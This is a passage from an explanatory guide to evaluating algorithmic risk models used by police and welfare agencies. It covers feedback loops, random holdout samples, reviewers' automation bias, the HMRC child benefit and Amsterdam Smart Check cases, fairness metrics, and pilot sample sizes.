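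Using the list in this way can distort the labels. An arrest seems to confirm the list's prediction, even if officers considered the suspect only because he was on the list. If developers train the next version on arrests for shootings, they will partly be training it to predict how police used the list.

According to Chicago magazine, the police said in 2016 that three out of four shooting victims that year had been on the list, a claim nobody outside the police could check. Such a figure means little unless we know how long the list was. In RAND's data, 79% of homicide victims had a criminal history, so a list of all 873,281 people with arrest records would have included about four in five homicide victims. More usefully, the model's developers reported that 29% of the 400 people ranked highest by a later version were involved in gun violence within 18 months, but RAND did not test that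 version.

The market for place-based prediction has changed since these evaluations. In 2023 Geolitica was preparing to close and move its customers to SoundThinking, which said it had not bought Geolitica's crime prediction code. The police in San Ramon, California, had already chosen a version without automated predictions. But police forces still use the method. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) lists a knife crime model at West Midlands Police in England as deployed, and warns of a feedback loop when officers discover offences through stop and search. The law limits predictions about individuals more tightly than predictions about places, at least in the European Union.

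### What retraining can and can't correct

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, developed a general theory of predictions that influence the outcomes they predict. They judge a model θ by its average error on the data that appear after an institution starts using it:

risk(θ) = average of L(Z; θ) over cases Z drawn from D(θ).

Here L is the penalty for a wrong prediction, and D(θ) is the data that result when the institution acts on the predictions of model θ. An ordinary test uses old data, which don't change with the model being tested. But θ appears twice in the formula, so the error can fall either because the predictions improve or because the institution's actions make them come true.

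Suppose residents of a district report 10 drug offences a week, and patrols find one more for every two offences the model predicts. If the model predicts θ offences, the police record 10 + 0.5θ. If the first model predicts 30, they record 25. After retraining, the model predicts 25 and the police record 22.5. With repeated retraining, the prediction and the record both settle at 20, so the measured error is zero, even though half of those 20 offences are on record only because the police acted on the prediction.

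Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable, meaning that retraining on the data it produces no longer changes it. Whether retraining produces a stable model depends on how strongly the data respond to the model. If patrols discovered 1.2 offences for every one predicted, the predictions would climb from 30 to 46 and then to 65. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023) reviews several extensions of the theory in which retraining converges on a stable model if this response is weak enough.

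*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) explains that a stable model doesn't necessarily have the lowest error after deployment. A model with either property may still not have learned the true crime rate, because its error is measured against recorded data. If a supplier promises that regular retraining will correct any bias, the evaluator should ask what data from outside the feedback loop would reveal that bias.

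### Simulating several rounds before deployment

An evaluator can look for a loop before the model affects anyone. She needs the developers' training code and a simple program that produces artificial cases:

1. Choose true rates for each district or group, including a version in which they are all equal.
2. Start with the agency's real records, or with artificial ones that contain a known imbalance.
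3. Let the model make its predictions, and turn them into patrols or investigations as the agency plans to.
4. Create the next records. Victims' reports should depend on the true rate, while discoveries should also depend on where officers went.
5. Retrain the model on the planned schedule, and repeat for at least as many rounds as the agency expects to use it.
6. Run the same simulation with patrols chosen at random, and compare both runs with the true rates.
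7. Repeat everything many times with different random numbers and with weaker and stronger assumptions about what patrols discover.

She should plot each district's share of patrols beside its share of true crime, because the hit rate alone would have been perfect in the North and South example. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) made this kind of comparison for Baltimore, and its maps show police spread more evenly across neighbourhoods on the first day than about a year later. *FairSense* (2025) describes a similar simulation in which police patrol the 50 places with the highest predictions each day, and measures how much each district is over-policed.

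The simulation can't establish how many extra offences real patrols would discover, so the evaluator has to assume a figure. If the feedback loop appears only when she assumes that patrols double the number of recorded offences, she may judge the risk small. If it appears when she assumes a 10% increase, the agency should change the training data or the way it uses the predictions.

In welfare, the feedback loop often preserves an error instead of enlarging it. Suppose tenants and homeowners both have a violation rate of 10%, but old records suggest 12% for tenants and 8% for homeowners. The agency investigates only tenants. It finds 100 violations among 1,000 of them, so it correctly lowers its estimate for tenants to about 10%. That is still above 8%, so it keeps investigating tenants and never discovers its mistake about homeowners. A lender has the same problem with applicants it always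 refuses. The error grows only if the agency labels people it hasn't investigated as having no violations in the training data. The evaluator should check for this, because it would make homeowners look safer every year.

### Reserving a random sample

The agency can guard against both problems by choosing some cases without the model. Suppose it has 10,000 claimants and can investigate 1,000 a year. Before the model ranks anyone, the agency draws 100 claimants at random, and then uses the model to choose the other 900. The first section gave a base rate of 5% and a hit rate of about 30%. At those rates, the 100 random investigations will find about 5 wrong claims, while 100 investigations chosen using the model would have found about 30. The agency finds about 25 fewer wrong claims a year in exchange for learning what the model is missing.

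One year's sample gives only a rough estimate. If the base rate is 5%, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points with 100 cases and about 2 with 500 cases collected over five years. Comparisons between groups need more cases, so an agency that wants an early warning should reserve a larger share in the first year. As in Rotterdam, investigators shouldn't know how a case was selected.

The random cases can serve as a test set on their own. If the agency also wants to retrain on the cases the model chose, it has to store each person's chance of selection and weight each case by the inverse of that chance. For example, a low-ranked claimant who had a 1% chance of investigation counts 100 times, while one near the top who was almost certain to be chosen counts about once. Ensign and colleagues apply the same correction to patrols.

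For police, the sample should randomise where officers patrol, but never whom they stop. Suppose the force in the first example reserves 10 of its 100 patrols and divides them equally between North and South. These patrols record five offences in each district, which suggests that crime is equal. But if the force adds these offences to the general record without marking them, the total becomes 155 to 45, and analysts can no longer separate them from the offences recorded by patrols that the model assigned.

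## Testing the staff, checks and appeals around the model

Random investigations give reliable labels only if the investigating officers reach the right answer. Their accuracy matters just as much in the cases a model selects, because agencies often defend a model by saying that a person makes the final decision. HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, said this about its child benefit checks in 2025. The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) reports that staff made each decision to stop a payment manually. HMRC later cleared 59% of the parents affected.

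An evaluator should therefore test the claim that a person makes the decision. Reviewers may follow the score out of habit, or suspect a mistake but lack the time or documents to correct it. They may also override the score more readily for some people than for others.

### How often Spanish police change the risk level

When a woman in Spain reports domestic violence, police ask her questions and enter the answers in a system called VioGén. It computes her risk level for another attack, which determines what protection she gets. Eticas Foundation's *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén* reports that officers kept the computed level in 95% of cases. The Markup's *Police are looking to algorithms to predict domestic violence* (2022) cautions that this estimate relies on limited data. In the version used until 2024, officers could raise the level but not lower it, according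 to a research poster by Martinez, Garcia and colleagues.

The 95% figure doesn't show whether officers were checking the score. Suppose VioGén rates 1,000 women and puts 50 of them too low. Officers would keep 95% of the levels whether they raised exactly those 50 or raised 50 at random, but the random changes would correct only two or three of the mistakes.

VioGén's outcomes are a further concern. The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), a reprint of a New York Times investigation, reports that VioGén rated the victims in 83% of 92,000 active cases as facing little risk. About 8% of the women rated at "negligible" risk and 14% of those rated at "low" risk reported further harm. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 747* cites a review of 98 killings in which 55 of the women killed had one of these two ratings.

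These 55 women account for 56% of the deaths, but the group rated as needing the least protection, to which they belonged, makes up 83% of cases. If that share was the same when the killings happened, women with higher ratings were about four times as likely to be killed, so the score does carry information. But most of the women killed were in the lowest-rated group. For a sample of these deaths, the evaluator should check whether the file already contained a warning and whether the officer could have acted on it.

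She should also list everyone else who sees the score. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* describes a judge who refused to bar a father from seeing his children, partly because the police had estimated a low risk. Seven months later the father killed both daughters.

Spain has since changed the system. VioGén-2 came into use in October 2024 and a new police protocol in July 2025, according to the Ministry of Territorial Policy and Democratic Memory (2025). The system now has four risk levels, from low to extreme, each with mandatory protection measures. The 95% figure describes the older version, so it needs to be measured again for the new one.

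### What reviewers do with wrong advice

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. Researchers can measure it by deliberately giving reviewers wrong advice.

In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, some of which contained planted errors. They caught 44% of the errors, including 29% of the smallest and 55% of the largest, and wrongly rejected 10% of the correct ratings. If welfare officers did equally well on the first section's 1,350 flagged claims, they would clear 418 of the 950 people with correct claims and 40 of the 400 with wrong claims. The hit rate would rise from 30% to 40%, and 532 people with correct claims would still be flagged.

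*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reports much less deference. Members of the American public followed wrong advice in 9% of trials, and cadets at the West Point military academy did so in 3.9%. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed wrong advice. But the 9% is 143 out of about 1,590 trials, which seem to include those where the advice was correct, so the public probably followed more than 9% of the wrong advice they received.

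The same problem affects a figure of 7% in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment in which medical experts estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue samples. In 38 of 560 assessments, wrong AI advice led an expert to abandon a correct judgement about whether the proportion was above 25%. But the 560 include cases where the advice was right. If the advice had been wrong in 100 of them, experts would have abandoned a correct judgement in 38% of the cases with wrong advice. Correct advice led an expert to fix a wrong judgement in 29 assessments, so on this measure the AI did slightly more harm than good. Time pressure didn't make experts abandon correct judgements more often, but it made their estimates less accurate.

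*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) tested 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles non-profits on 45 difficult questions about food stamps, the American benefit for buying food. Caseworkers without help answered 49% correctly. The others saw suggestions that the researchers presented as a chatbot's, some of them deliberately wrong. On easy questions, a wrong suggestion cut accuracy by two-thirds, so a group that would have got 75% right alone would get about 25%.

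The caseworkers also ignored some good advice. When every suggestion was correct, they got only 65% of the hardest questions right, compared with 22% without help. Even the least accurate chatbots, which were right 53% to 73% of the time, raised average accuracy by 8 percentage points. An agency that looked only at this average would miss the damage done by the wrong suggestions.

Laboratory results may not apply to an agency's own staff. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Many of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task. Experts doing a task from their own job showed much less bias, or none.

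Staff may override scores unevenly, so a high override rate does not prove good oversight. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges, cites a sentencing study in which a defendant's age, marital status, employment and race all predicted when judges departed from a risk tool's advice. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* describes a bail reform in Kentucky where judges overrode the recommended default to impose harsher conditions more often for Black defendants than for comparable white defendants.

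### The British child benefit checks

HMRC's checks used a fixed rule for matching data, not a learned model. The Home Office compared child benefit claimants with airline passenger records and returned the names of those who appeared to have been abroad for 12 weeks or more. These records show who intended to fly, so a cancelled trip can look like a departure. They also miss returns by ferry, train or across the Irish land border.

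The Detail's *Calls for inquiry as faulty Home Office data* reports that a mother was recorded as taking a flight while she was in hospital with sepsis. The Detail's *HMRC ‘urgently reviewing’ flawed benefit crackdown as families impacted across the UK* reports that another parent lost his payments over a five-day family holiday in Vienna in 2023.

HMRC had run a pilot in 2024 on a random sample of 200,000 claimants. Before contacting anyone, experienced staff searched payroll tax records and removed people who still had a job in Britain. HMRC then stopped the remaining claimants' payments and asked them to prove that they lived in the country. It judged 61% of these claimants ineligible and treated the pilot as a success.

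The checks that began in August 2025 differed from the pilot in three ways:

- HMRC moved the payroll check to the end of the process. The experienced staff were not available, and it considered the check too complicated for the temporary workers who replaced them.
- People who had travelled to most European countries received a 14-page form with 73 questions, which nobody had tested. The pilot's form had 14 questions.
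- The travel data went back five years instead of one. HMRC noticed this only after the checks had begun. The pilot's one-year limit would have excluded the holiday in Vienna.

Staff agreed the first two changes at a workshop, and no senior official was responsible for the scheme as a whole. The National Audit Office gives these results as of April 2026:

| | Pilot | First rollout |
|---|---|---|
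| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Cleared by the payroll check | 527, before payments stopped | 5,327, after payments stopped |
| Confirmed eligible in other ways | 1,411 | 8,829 |
| Judged ineligible | 2,245 | 9,010 |
| Still open | 0 | 628 |

In the rollout, HMRC therefore stopped the payments of 14,156 parents whom it later cleared. Press reports put the number at about 17,000. Polish Express' *Algorytm niesłusznie odbiera zasiłki. Ciemna strona brytyjskich świadczeń*, citing the Guardian, gave 17,048, along with just over 1,100 ineligible parents and more than 5,500 open cases. Those were interim figures. By the end of December, HMRC had completed only a tenth of the cases it would eventually judge ineligible. It is unclear why the number of entitled parents later fell. The National Audit Office's press release *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce Child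 Benefit fraud* mentions "over 8000", which seems to leave out the parents cleared by the payroll check.

Even the final figures are uncertain in both directions. HMRC stopped paying people who didn't reply, so some of the 9,010 may have been entitled. After the complaints began, it let parents confirm their eligibility by phone without documents and used a simpler payroll check, so some of the 14,156 may not have been entitled.

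Dropping the payroll check explains only part of the damage. If HMRC had checked payroll records before stopping payments, 5,327 parents would have kept theirs, but 8,829 other eligible parents would still have had theirs stopped. HMRC could have foreseen this from the pilot, in which 39% of the parents whose payments were stopped were eligible. It took the other 61% as a reason to stop payments immediately.

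The pilot could also have revealed the problem with the Irish border. PublicTechnology's *HMRC restores 17000 child benefit claims after data sharing bungle* (2026) reports that an HMRC director told MPs the pilot had probably covered only about 140 cases in Northern Ireland, perhaps too few to show the problem. But with 140 cases, the margin of error on the share of eligible parents is about 8 percentage points, so comparing Northern Ireland with the rest of the country would have shown any large difference.

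The checks did find real overpayments, and HMRC estimates that they saved £60 million. When HMRC restarted them in March 2026, it brought back the payroll check, added ferry and rail data, shortened the forms and gave parents a month to reply before stopping any payment. This last change costs the agency little, since an extra month of child benefit for a family with two children is about £195.

### How a flag becomes a penalty

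In South Africa, claimants can lose their social grants without anyone deciding that they are ineligible. According to Business Day, the grants agency identified 210,000 people whose recorded income appeared too high, and it cancelled 70,000 grants in the 2025/26 financial year. Kelle Howson of the Institute for Economic Justice, a research institute, said most cancellations happened because the beneficiary had not completed a review. Some people never received the notice or couldn't afford the journey.

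The institute also found that 54% of exclusions based on bank checks were wrong, partly because the databases were out of date. That figure covers only the relief grant introduced during the Covid-19 pandemic and may not apply to the other grants. Howson concludes that the reviews aren't finding fraud at the rate the government expects. But some people may have skipped a review because they knew they were ineligible, so the cancellations don't show how much fraud there was.

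In the first section's example, suppose the agency stops the benefit of anyone who doesn't reply, and 10% of the 950 flagged people with correct claims don't reply. Then 95 households lose money they are entitled to, even if the officers never make a mistake. If the agency records these households as violations, its hit rate appears to rise from 30% to 37%, and the next model learns to flag similar people.

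The evaluator should phone or visit a random sample of people who didn't reply to find out how many were entitled. The agency should record "no reply" separately from "ineligible". If its only evidence is a data match, it should keep paying while it investigates.

### Planting errors among the reviewers' cases

The evaluator can measure how well reviewers correct the model by adding cases with known answers to their work:

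1. Choose 200 closed cases on which two experienced officers independently agree. Include some that the model didn't flag, if reviewers are supposed to catch those too.
2. Make three copies of each, one with the correct score, one with a wrong score and one with no score. Give each copy to a different reviewer, chosen at random.
3. Change the names and mix the copies with ordinary work. Tell staff that test cases exist, but not which ones they are, and make sure that no decision on a copy can affect a real claimant.
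4. Record the final decision, the time taken and the documents opened. In *EduPanel*, experts often recognised errors but rarely changed their own ratings, so asking reviewers whether they agree with the score is not enough.
5. Compare the decisions made with a wrong score with those made without a score.

Suppose reviewers act against 15% of correct claims when they see no score, and 40% when they see a wrong high score. The wrong score then raises the rate of wrong decisions by 25 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 8 points. The evaluator should also compare groups. If reviewers correct 60% of wrong flags for native speakers but only 40% for people with weak language skills, the review makes the model's errors fall more heavily on the second group.

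The time reviewers spend on each case can show whether they are reviewing it at all. If a file takes 12 minutes to read and half of the decisions take less than two, then in most of those cases the reviewer can't have read the file. Reviewers may have a target of 30 cases an hour.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends training reviewers on cases known to be wrong, showing them which factors produced the score, and making sure overriding the score doesn't harm their careers. It also cites a study of Kentucky judges who adjusted their decisions to a risk tool's recommendations, then gradually returned to their old habits. The evaluator should therefore repeat the test after six months.

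### Tracing an appeal to the restored payment

A low number of appeals is weak evidence that decisions are right. While HMRC was stopping child benefit payments to thousands of entitled parents, total complaints about the benefit didn't rise. *Due Process on Hold* (Daw, Pache and Zhou, 2026) cites the legal scholar Jerry Mashaw's argument that appeals reveal only a small share of an agency's errors.

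Daw and colleagues studied Missouri's food-stamp call centres, where applicants had to complete an interview. The phone lines were so congested that about half of all refusals were for procedural reasons, such as a missed interview, and a court ruled that this violated applicants' right to a fair procedure. People trying to respond to a risk model's flag can face the same congestion, although no such model was involved in Missouri.

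To find such obstacles, the evaluator can follow about 30 past cases in which the claimant was right, and have a few volunteers go through the process themselves:

| Stage | What to measure | What went wrong elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Share of people who receive it and can explain why they were flagged | Only 35% of women knew their VioGén risk score |
| Evidence | Hours and money needed to collect it | HMRC asked some parents for bank statements, travel bookings and letters from a doctor and a school |
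| Contact | Share of calls that reach a person | Missouri's call centres lost 54.5% of calls |
| Decision | Days until an officer reads the evidence | HMRC still had 7% of eligible parents' cases open at the end of December |
| Payment | Days until all the missing money arrives | HMRC couldn't say how long this took on average |

She should report the slowest cases as well as the average, and check that the agency has cancelled any debt and corrected the label. Otherwise, the model could flag the claimant again because of the same false record.

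### Working out how many staff the flags require

The number of officers limits how many people the model can safely flag. Here is a year's work for the 1,350 flags. The number of calls follows HMRC's experience of slightly under one per enquiry, and the other figures are guesses that an agency should replace with its own timings:

| Task | Number | Hours each | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 1,350 | 3 | 4,050 |
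| Phone calls | 1,280 | 0.25 | 320 |
| Appeals, for 5% of flags | 68 | 6 | 408 |
| All tasks | | | 4,778 |

If an officer spends 1,200 hours a year on cases, the agency needs four officers, with almost no time to spare. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of food-stamp reviews, assumes that reviewers correct 80% of the real errors they see, and that failed corrections also take time. At that rate, the four officers would correct 320 of the 400 wrong claims and spend about 15 hours per corrected claim.

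Phone lines need spare capacity because people who can't get through often try again. If 54.5% of calls fail, as in Missouri, and 80% of callers try again after each failed call, 1,000 people make about 1,770 calls. Daw and colleagues show that a standard staffing formula underestimates the staff needed when callers retry, because it assumes that callers who hang up never call back.

Timing matters as much as the yearly total. HMRC opened fewer than 450 enquiries a week until mid-September 2025, then 5,240 in one week of October. Weekly calls rose from 141 to more than 3,200 in seven weeks. If the agency in the example sent out all 1,350 flags at once, its four officers would take a year to deal with them. If it also stopped payments on the day it flagged the claims, the 950 households with correct claims would wait an average of six months for their money. It should instead release about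 110 flags a month, and fewer when an officer is ill or leaves.

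## Running the system on live cases before it counts

An agency that releases its flags a few at a time can learn from the first ones before it sends the rest. It can learn more, and at less risk to claimants, by bringing the model into use in four stages:

| Stage | What happens | What it can reveal that the stage before can't |
|---|---|---|
| Historical test | The model scores old cases with recorded outcomes | Whether the model predicts anything useful |
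| Shadow run | The model scores new cases as they arrive, but nobody acts on the scores | Missing or late data, a changed mix of applicants, far too many flags |
| Pilot | Officers act on the scores for a limited time | How staff use the flags, how claimants respond, how much work follows |
| Staged rollout | One office or region after another starts using the model | Rare errors, problems in small groups, gaming that takes time to spread |

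Old files can make a model look better than it is because they include information added after the decision. The cleaner's file from two years ago contains her landlord's corrected rent figure and tax data that arrived six weeks after she applied. On the day she applied, those fields were empty, and the model might have treated the blanks as a sign of risk. A historical test misses this problem unless the agency saved each record as it was on the day of the decision.

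A shadow run catches some problems, but officers don't see the scores, so they can't defer to them, and claimants don't get letters they might fail to answer. Those problems appear only in a pilot. Each stage should also test the same system that the next stage will use, which HMRC's child benefit rollout did not do.

### Getting outcomes from a shadow run

The evaluator can count flags from the first day. If caseworkers flag 70 of every 1,000 applications and the model flags 300, the evaluator knows that something is wrong before any investigation is finished.

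To compare the quality of the flags, the agency should check the applications that only one method flagged. Suppose the caseworkers and the model each flag 70 of 1,000 applications, and 30 applications are on both lists. Those 30 can't show which method is better, so the agency should check the 40 that only the caseworkers flagged and the 40 that only the model flagged. If 20 of the caseworkers' 40 contain a serious error, compared with 12 of the model's, the caseworkers are probably better, although with so few cases the difference could be luck. The evaluator should also have officers check a random 100 of the 890 applications that neither method flagged, to see what both miss.

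The officers checking the files shouldn't know which list each one came from. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has used this safeguard in live work. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* describes a model that looks for fraud in requests for early benefit payments, and says the employee who handles a referral sees no risk rating and isn't told that the model made it. Foxglove's *We forced the DWP to explain its benefits fraud algorithm* reports that caseworkers using a DWP algorithm received a randomised mix of high-scoring and low-scoring cases. Checking the low-scoring cases also shows how much the model misses.

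### Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair model

Amsterdam went through most of these stages with a model called Smart Check, and let outsiders examine the results. Caseworkers there decide which welfare applications to send to investigators, who can demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to figures from a city adviser in Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city wanted Smart Check to take over the caseworkers' first screening, send fewer people to investigators, and find errors in a larger share of the applications investigated. It hoped to keep up to 125 people a year out of debt collection and save €2.4 million.

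Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes the Smart Check model and its tests. The model was an explainable boosting machine, which learns a separate curve for each feature and adds up their values, so staff could see how much each feature contributed to a score. It used 15 features, such as earlier benefits, total assets and the number of addresses on file. None recorded gender or nationality, and the city had also dropped age after objections from a council of benefit recipients and their advocates. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to the investigators.

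The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. It then ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and experts reinvestigated the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Because the applications were no longer new, this was a historical test with fresh labels rather than a true shadow run. It was still much better than Rotterdam's test, which used only old investigations.

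The fresh labels exposed a bias. The model wrongly selected people of non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people of Western nationality. The city also examined its caseworkers' decisions, which agencies rarely do, and found that they had a different bias:

| | More often wrongly flagged, by nationality | More often wrongly flagged, by gender |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
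| First model | Non-Dutch, by 30% | Men, by 14% |
| Corrected model, before the pilot | Almost no difference | Men, as before |
| Corrected model, in the pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

The developers made the correction by reweighting, which makes some training cases count more than others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 45 of 100 Western applicants and 60 of 100 non-Western applicants in the training data had a serious error, an average of 52.5%. The developers would count each Western applicant with an error as 52.5/45 = 1.17 people and each non-Western applicant with an error as 52.5/60 = 0.88. They would adjust the weights of applicants without errors in the opposite direction. Both groups would then have an error rate of 52.5% in the weighted data, so features that distinguish the two groups would be less useful to the model.

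After reweighting, the nationality gap nearly vanished. Internal tests also suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers at choosing applications to investigate. The city then moved on to a pilot with real consequences. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that equal results for migrants as a whole could hide unequal results for migrant women, or for migrant women in certain postcodes. Reweighting had already widened the gap between full-time parents and other applicants, but the city's own bias analysis didn't include whether applicants had children.

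### Why equalising one measure widened another

Amsterdam judged fairness by the false positive share, which is the number of people wrongly flagged in a group divided by everybody in that group. It chose this measure in order to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. Lighthouse Reports' figures for the first model allow a comparison with three other measures. Here they are for 1,000 Dutch and 1,000 non-Dutch applicants, with rounded counts:

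| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged (everyone flagged, out of the whole group) | 346 of 1,000 (34.6%) | 530 of 1,000 (53.0%) |
| False positive share (wrongly flagged, out of the whole group) | 137 of 1,000 (13.7%) | 177 of 1,000 (17.7%) |
| False positive rate (wrongly flagged, out of those who didn't merit investigation) | 137 of 530 (25.9%) | 177 of 403 (43.9%) |
| False discovery rate (wrongly flagged, out of everyone flagged) | 137 of 346 (39.6%) | 177 of 530 (33.3%) |

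The model looks biased against non-Dutch applicants on the first three measures and against Dutch applicants on the last. If b is the share of a group that merits investigation, the measures are connected by

false positive share = (1 − b) × false positive rate = share flagged × false discovery rate.

In these data b is 47% for Dutch applicants and 60% for non-Dutch applicants. Suppose a correction takes 80 non-Dutch applicants off the list, 40 of them wrongly flagged and 40 rightly flagged. The false positive share is now 13.7% for both groups, as the city wanted. But the false discovery rate for non-Dutch applicants falls to 137 out of 450, or 30.4%, which widens the gap in that rate between the two groups from about 6 percentage points to 9. The false positive rate for non-Dutch applicants is 137 out of 403, or 34%. Among applicants who have done nothing wrong, non-Dutch applicants would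 still be about a third more likely to be flagged than Dutch applicants.

The city could instead equalise the false discovery rate by wrongly flagging 232 non-Dutch applicants rather than 177, or 104 Dutch applicants rather than 137. Either change would widen the gap in the false positive share.

Lighthouse Reports found that Amsterdam's reweighting widened the gap in the false discovery rate, but it overstates the problem when it says that reducing bias on one definition will always increase it on another. In the example, the correction narrowed the gaps between groups in both the share flagged and the false positive rate, and a more accurate model could narrow all the gaps at once. The formula guarantees only that if b differs between groups and the model wrongly flags anyone, the false positive share and the false positive rate can't both be equal across groups.

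For welfare checks, the false positive rate seems the fairer measure, because it compares people who have all done nothing wrong. The false positive share is easier to measure, though, because it requires outcomes only for the people flagged, while the false positive rate also requires a random check of those who weren't. An evaluator should report all four measures, but the agency should choose which one it will base its decision on before it sees any results.

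No measure can correct for biased labels, and the city admitted that its labels depended on subjective judgement. If its staff were quicker to call a non-Dutch applicant's file suspicious, part of the difference between 47% and 60% comes from their labelling, and the false positive counts are wrong too.

### A threshold set on the wrong mix of cases

More than half of the training cases were labeled "investigation worthy", but caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of the people they screened. The scores therefore need the same odds correction as Rotterdam's.

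Suppose the scores are calibrated on data where half the cases are positive, so that 56% of the people with a score of 0.56 merit investigation. Their odds are 0.56/0.44, or 1.27. If only 7% of live applicants merit investigation, the overall odds fall from 1 in the training data to 0.07/0.93, or 0.075, and the odds for each score must be multiplied by the same 0.075. A score of 0.56 then has odds of 0.096, which is a chance of about 9%. The city would be sending investigators to some people with only that chance of having a serious error, even if officials thought the threshold selected people who were more likely than not to have one. To select people with a true chance of at least 56%, the city would have needed a threshold of about 0.94.

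This only illustrates the problem, because 7% is the share that caseworkers flagged, and nobody knows the share that really merited investigation. With Rotterdam's rate of 21%, the same score meant a chance of about 25%. Lighthouse Reports concluded that the threshold was too low, based on the number of false positives in the pilot, and that the city could easily have raised it. A week of shadow running would probably have shown this by revealing how many live applications scored above 0.56.

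### What the pilot could and couldn't show

The pilot ran from June to August 2023 according to Lighthouse Reports, or from April to August according to the city. The model screened nearly 1,600 applications. Investigations rose instead of falling, and investigators were hardly more likely than before to find a real problem. The model was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and the nationality gap had reversed, so Dutch applicants now fared worse.

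The reversal is puzzling because the model had been corrected and had apparently passed. Lighthouse Reports found it harder to explain than the threshold error. Live applicants may have differed from those in the earlier test. Chance may also have played a part, because the 22% difference may rest on few people. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women. The gap would be 2.2 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 3.1, so the true gap could be anywhere from 5 points against women to 1 point against men. If the model wrongly flagged 20% of the men, the same relative difference would be just large enough to rule out chance.

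In late November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on a contract with the consulting firm Deloitte.

The city and Lighthouse Reports still disagree about how well the model performed. The city's account on openresearch.amsterdam reports that in the final evaluation the model seemed to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The disagreement is hard to settle because the model had entirely replaced the caseworkers' screening, so each side has to compare the pilot with an earlier period, when the applicants may have been different.

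The Pulitzer Center's article says that a person reviewed the same applications at the same time, which would have provided a comparison with the model. But the article may be describing a later step, because Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the official entry for Smart Check, states that an enforcement officer checked whether each flagged application was really worth investigating. Checking applications the model has already flagged doesn't show which ones a caseworker would have chosen without it.

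Stopping was reasonable because, by Lighthouse Reports' figures, the model had failed at its main task of reducing investigations. But the city then went back to caseworkers whom its own analysis had found biased against women and Dutch applicants. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, called this "a bit like no decision". It is not known whether the women in the pilot would have fared better with the caseworkers.

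### Keeping a comparison group

To avoid this, the agency can randomly assign each application to the model or to caseworkers. Amsterdam could have split its 1,600 applications this way, with about 800 going to each. People in both halves would have applied in the same months under the same rules, so any difference in the number of investigations, the hit rate or the wrong flags per group would have come from the screening method or from chance.

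As in the shadow run, the investigating officers shouldn't know which method flagged an application, and they should check a few that neither method flagged. If staff can't use two methods at once, the agency can randomise by office or by week, though it will need more applications because those from the same office or week tend to be alike.

When the agency reviews existing claims, a third group chosen purely at random is useful because only a random group can show whether the AI finds incorrect claims at a higher rate than random selection. Tech Monitor's *DWP’s fraud and error checking AI still displaying signs of bias* reports a parliamentary hearing in which an MP pointed out that 30% of claims were incorrect in both the DWP's targeted reviews and its random samples. He asked why the department should spend money on targeting if it did no better. An official replied that AI could achieve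 a higher hit rate.

### How many people a pilot needs

Suppose the agency wants to know whether the model wrongly flags 8% of women and 5% of men. For two groups of equal size, the number needed in each is about

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The factor 7.84 gives 80% power, which means that if the difference is real, the pilot will detect it four times out of five. It also limits false alarms to 5% when there is no difference. Here n is 7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.0736) / 0.0009, or just over 1,050 men and 1,050 women.

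Halving the difference you want to detect roughly quadruples the number of cases you need. To detect the gap between 10% and 12.2% from the Amsterdam example, the city would have needed about 3,200 men and 3,200 women. If 1,600 applications took three months, 6,400 would take a year. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months of testing.

A pilot has to run even longer when one of the groups is small. If one applicant in ten belongs to a minority with a wrong-flag rate of 8%, and the rate for everyone else is 5%, the agency needs about 690 people from the minority and 6,200 others to detect the difference. The false discovery rate is even harder to compare, because it is calculated only from people the model flags. If the model flags 15% of 1,600 applicants, the agency has only 240 people to compare across all the groups.

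A shadow run can supply many of these cases without burdening anyone. The agency should use it to look for gaps between groups, and use the pilot to test what depends on people's reactions. It should also repeat the shadow run after every correction. Amsterdam first tested its corrected model on live applications when the model's flags already counted.

### Deciding in advance when to stop

Officials who have spent years on a model will find reasons to continue after a bad month. Its opponents will find reasons to stop after one bad case. The agency should therefore write down the rules before the pilot begins and name the person who must apply them. For the first section's agency, which expects about 110 flags a month, the rules could be:

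- Pause if the model flags more than 165 people in a month.
- Stop if, after 300 investigations, the hit rate is no higher than in the comparison group.
- Stop if the data show that the model wrongly flags one group more often than another, by more than chance would explain.
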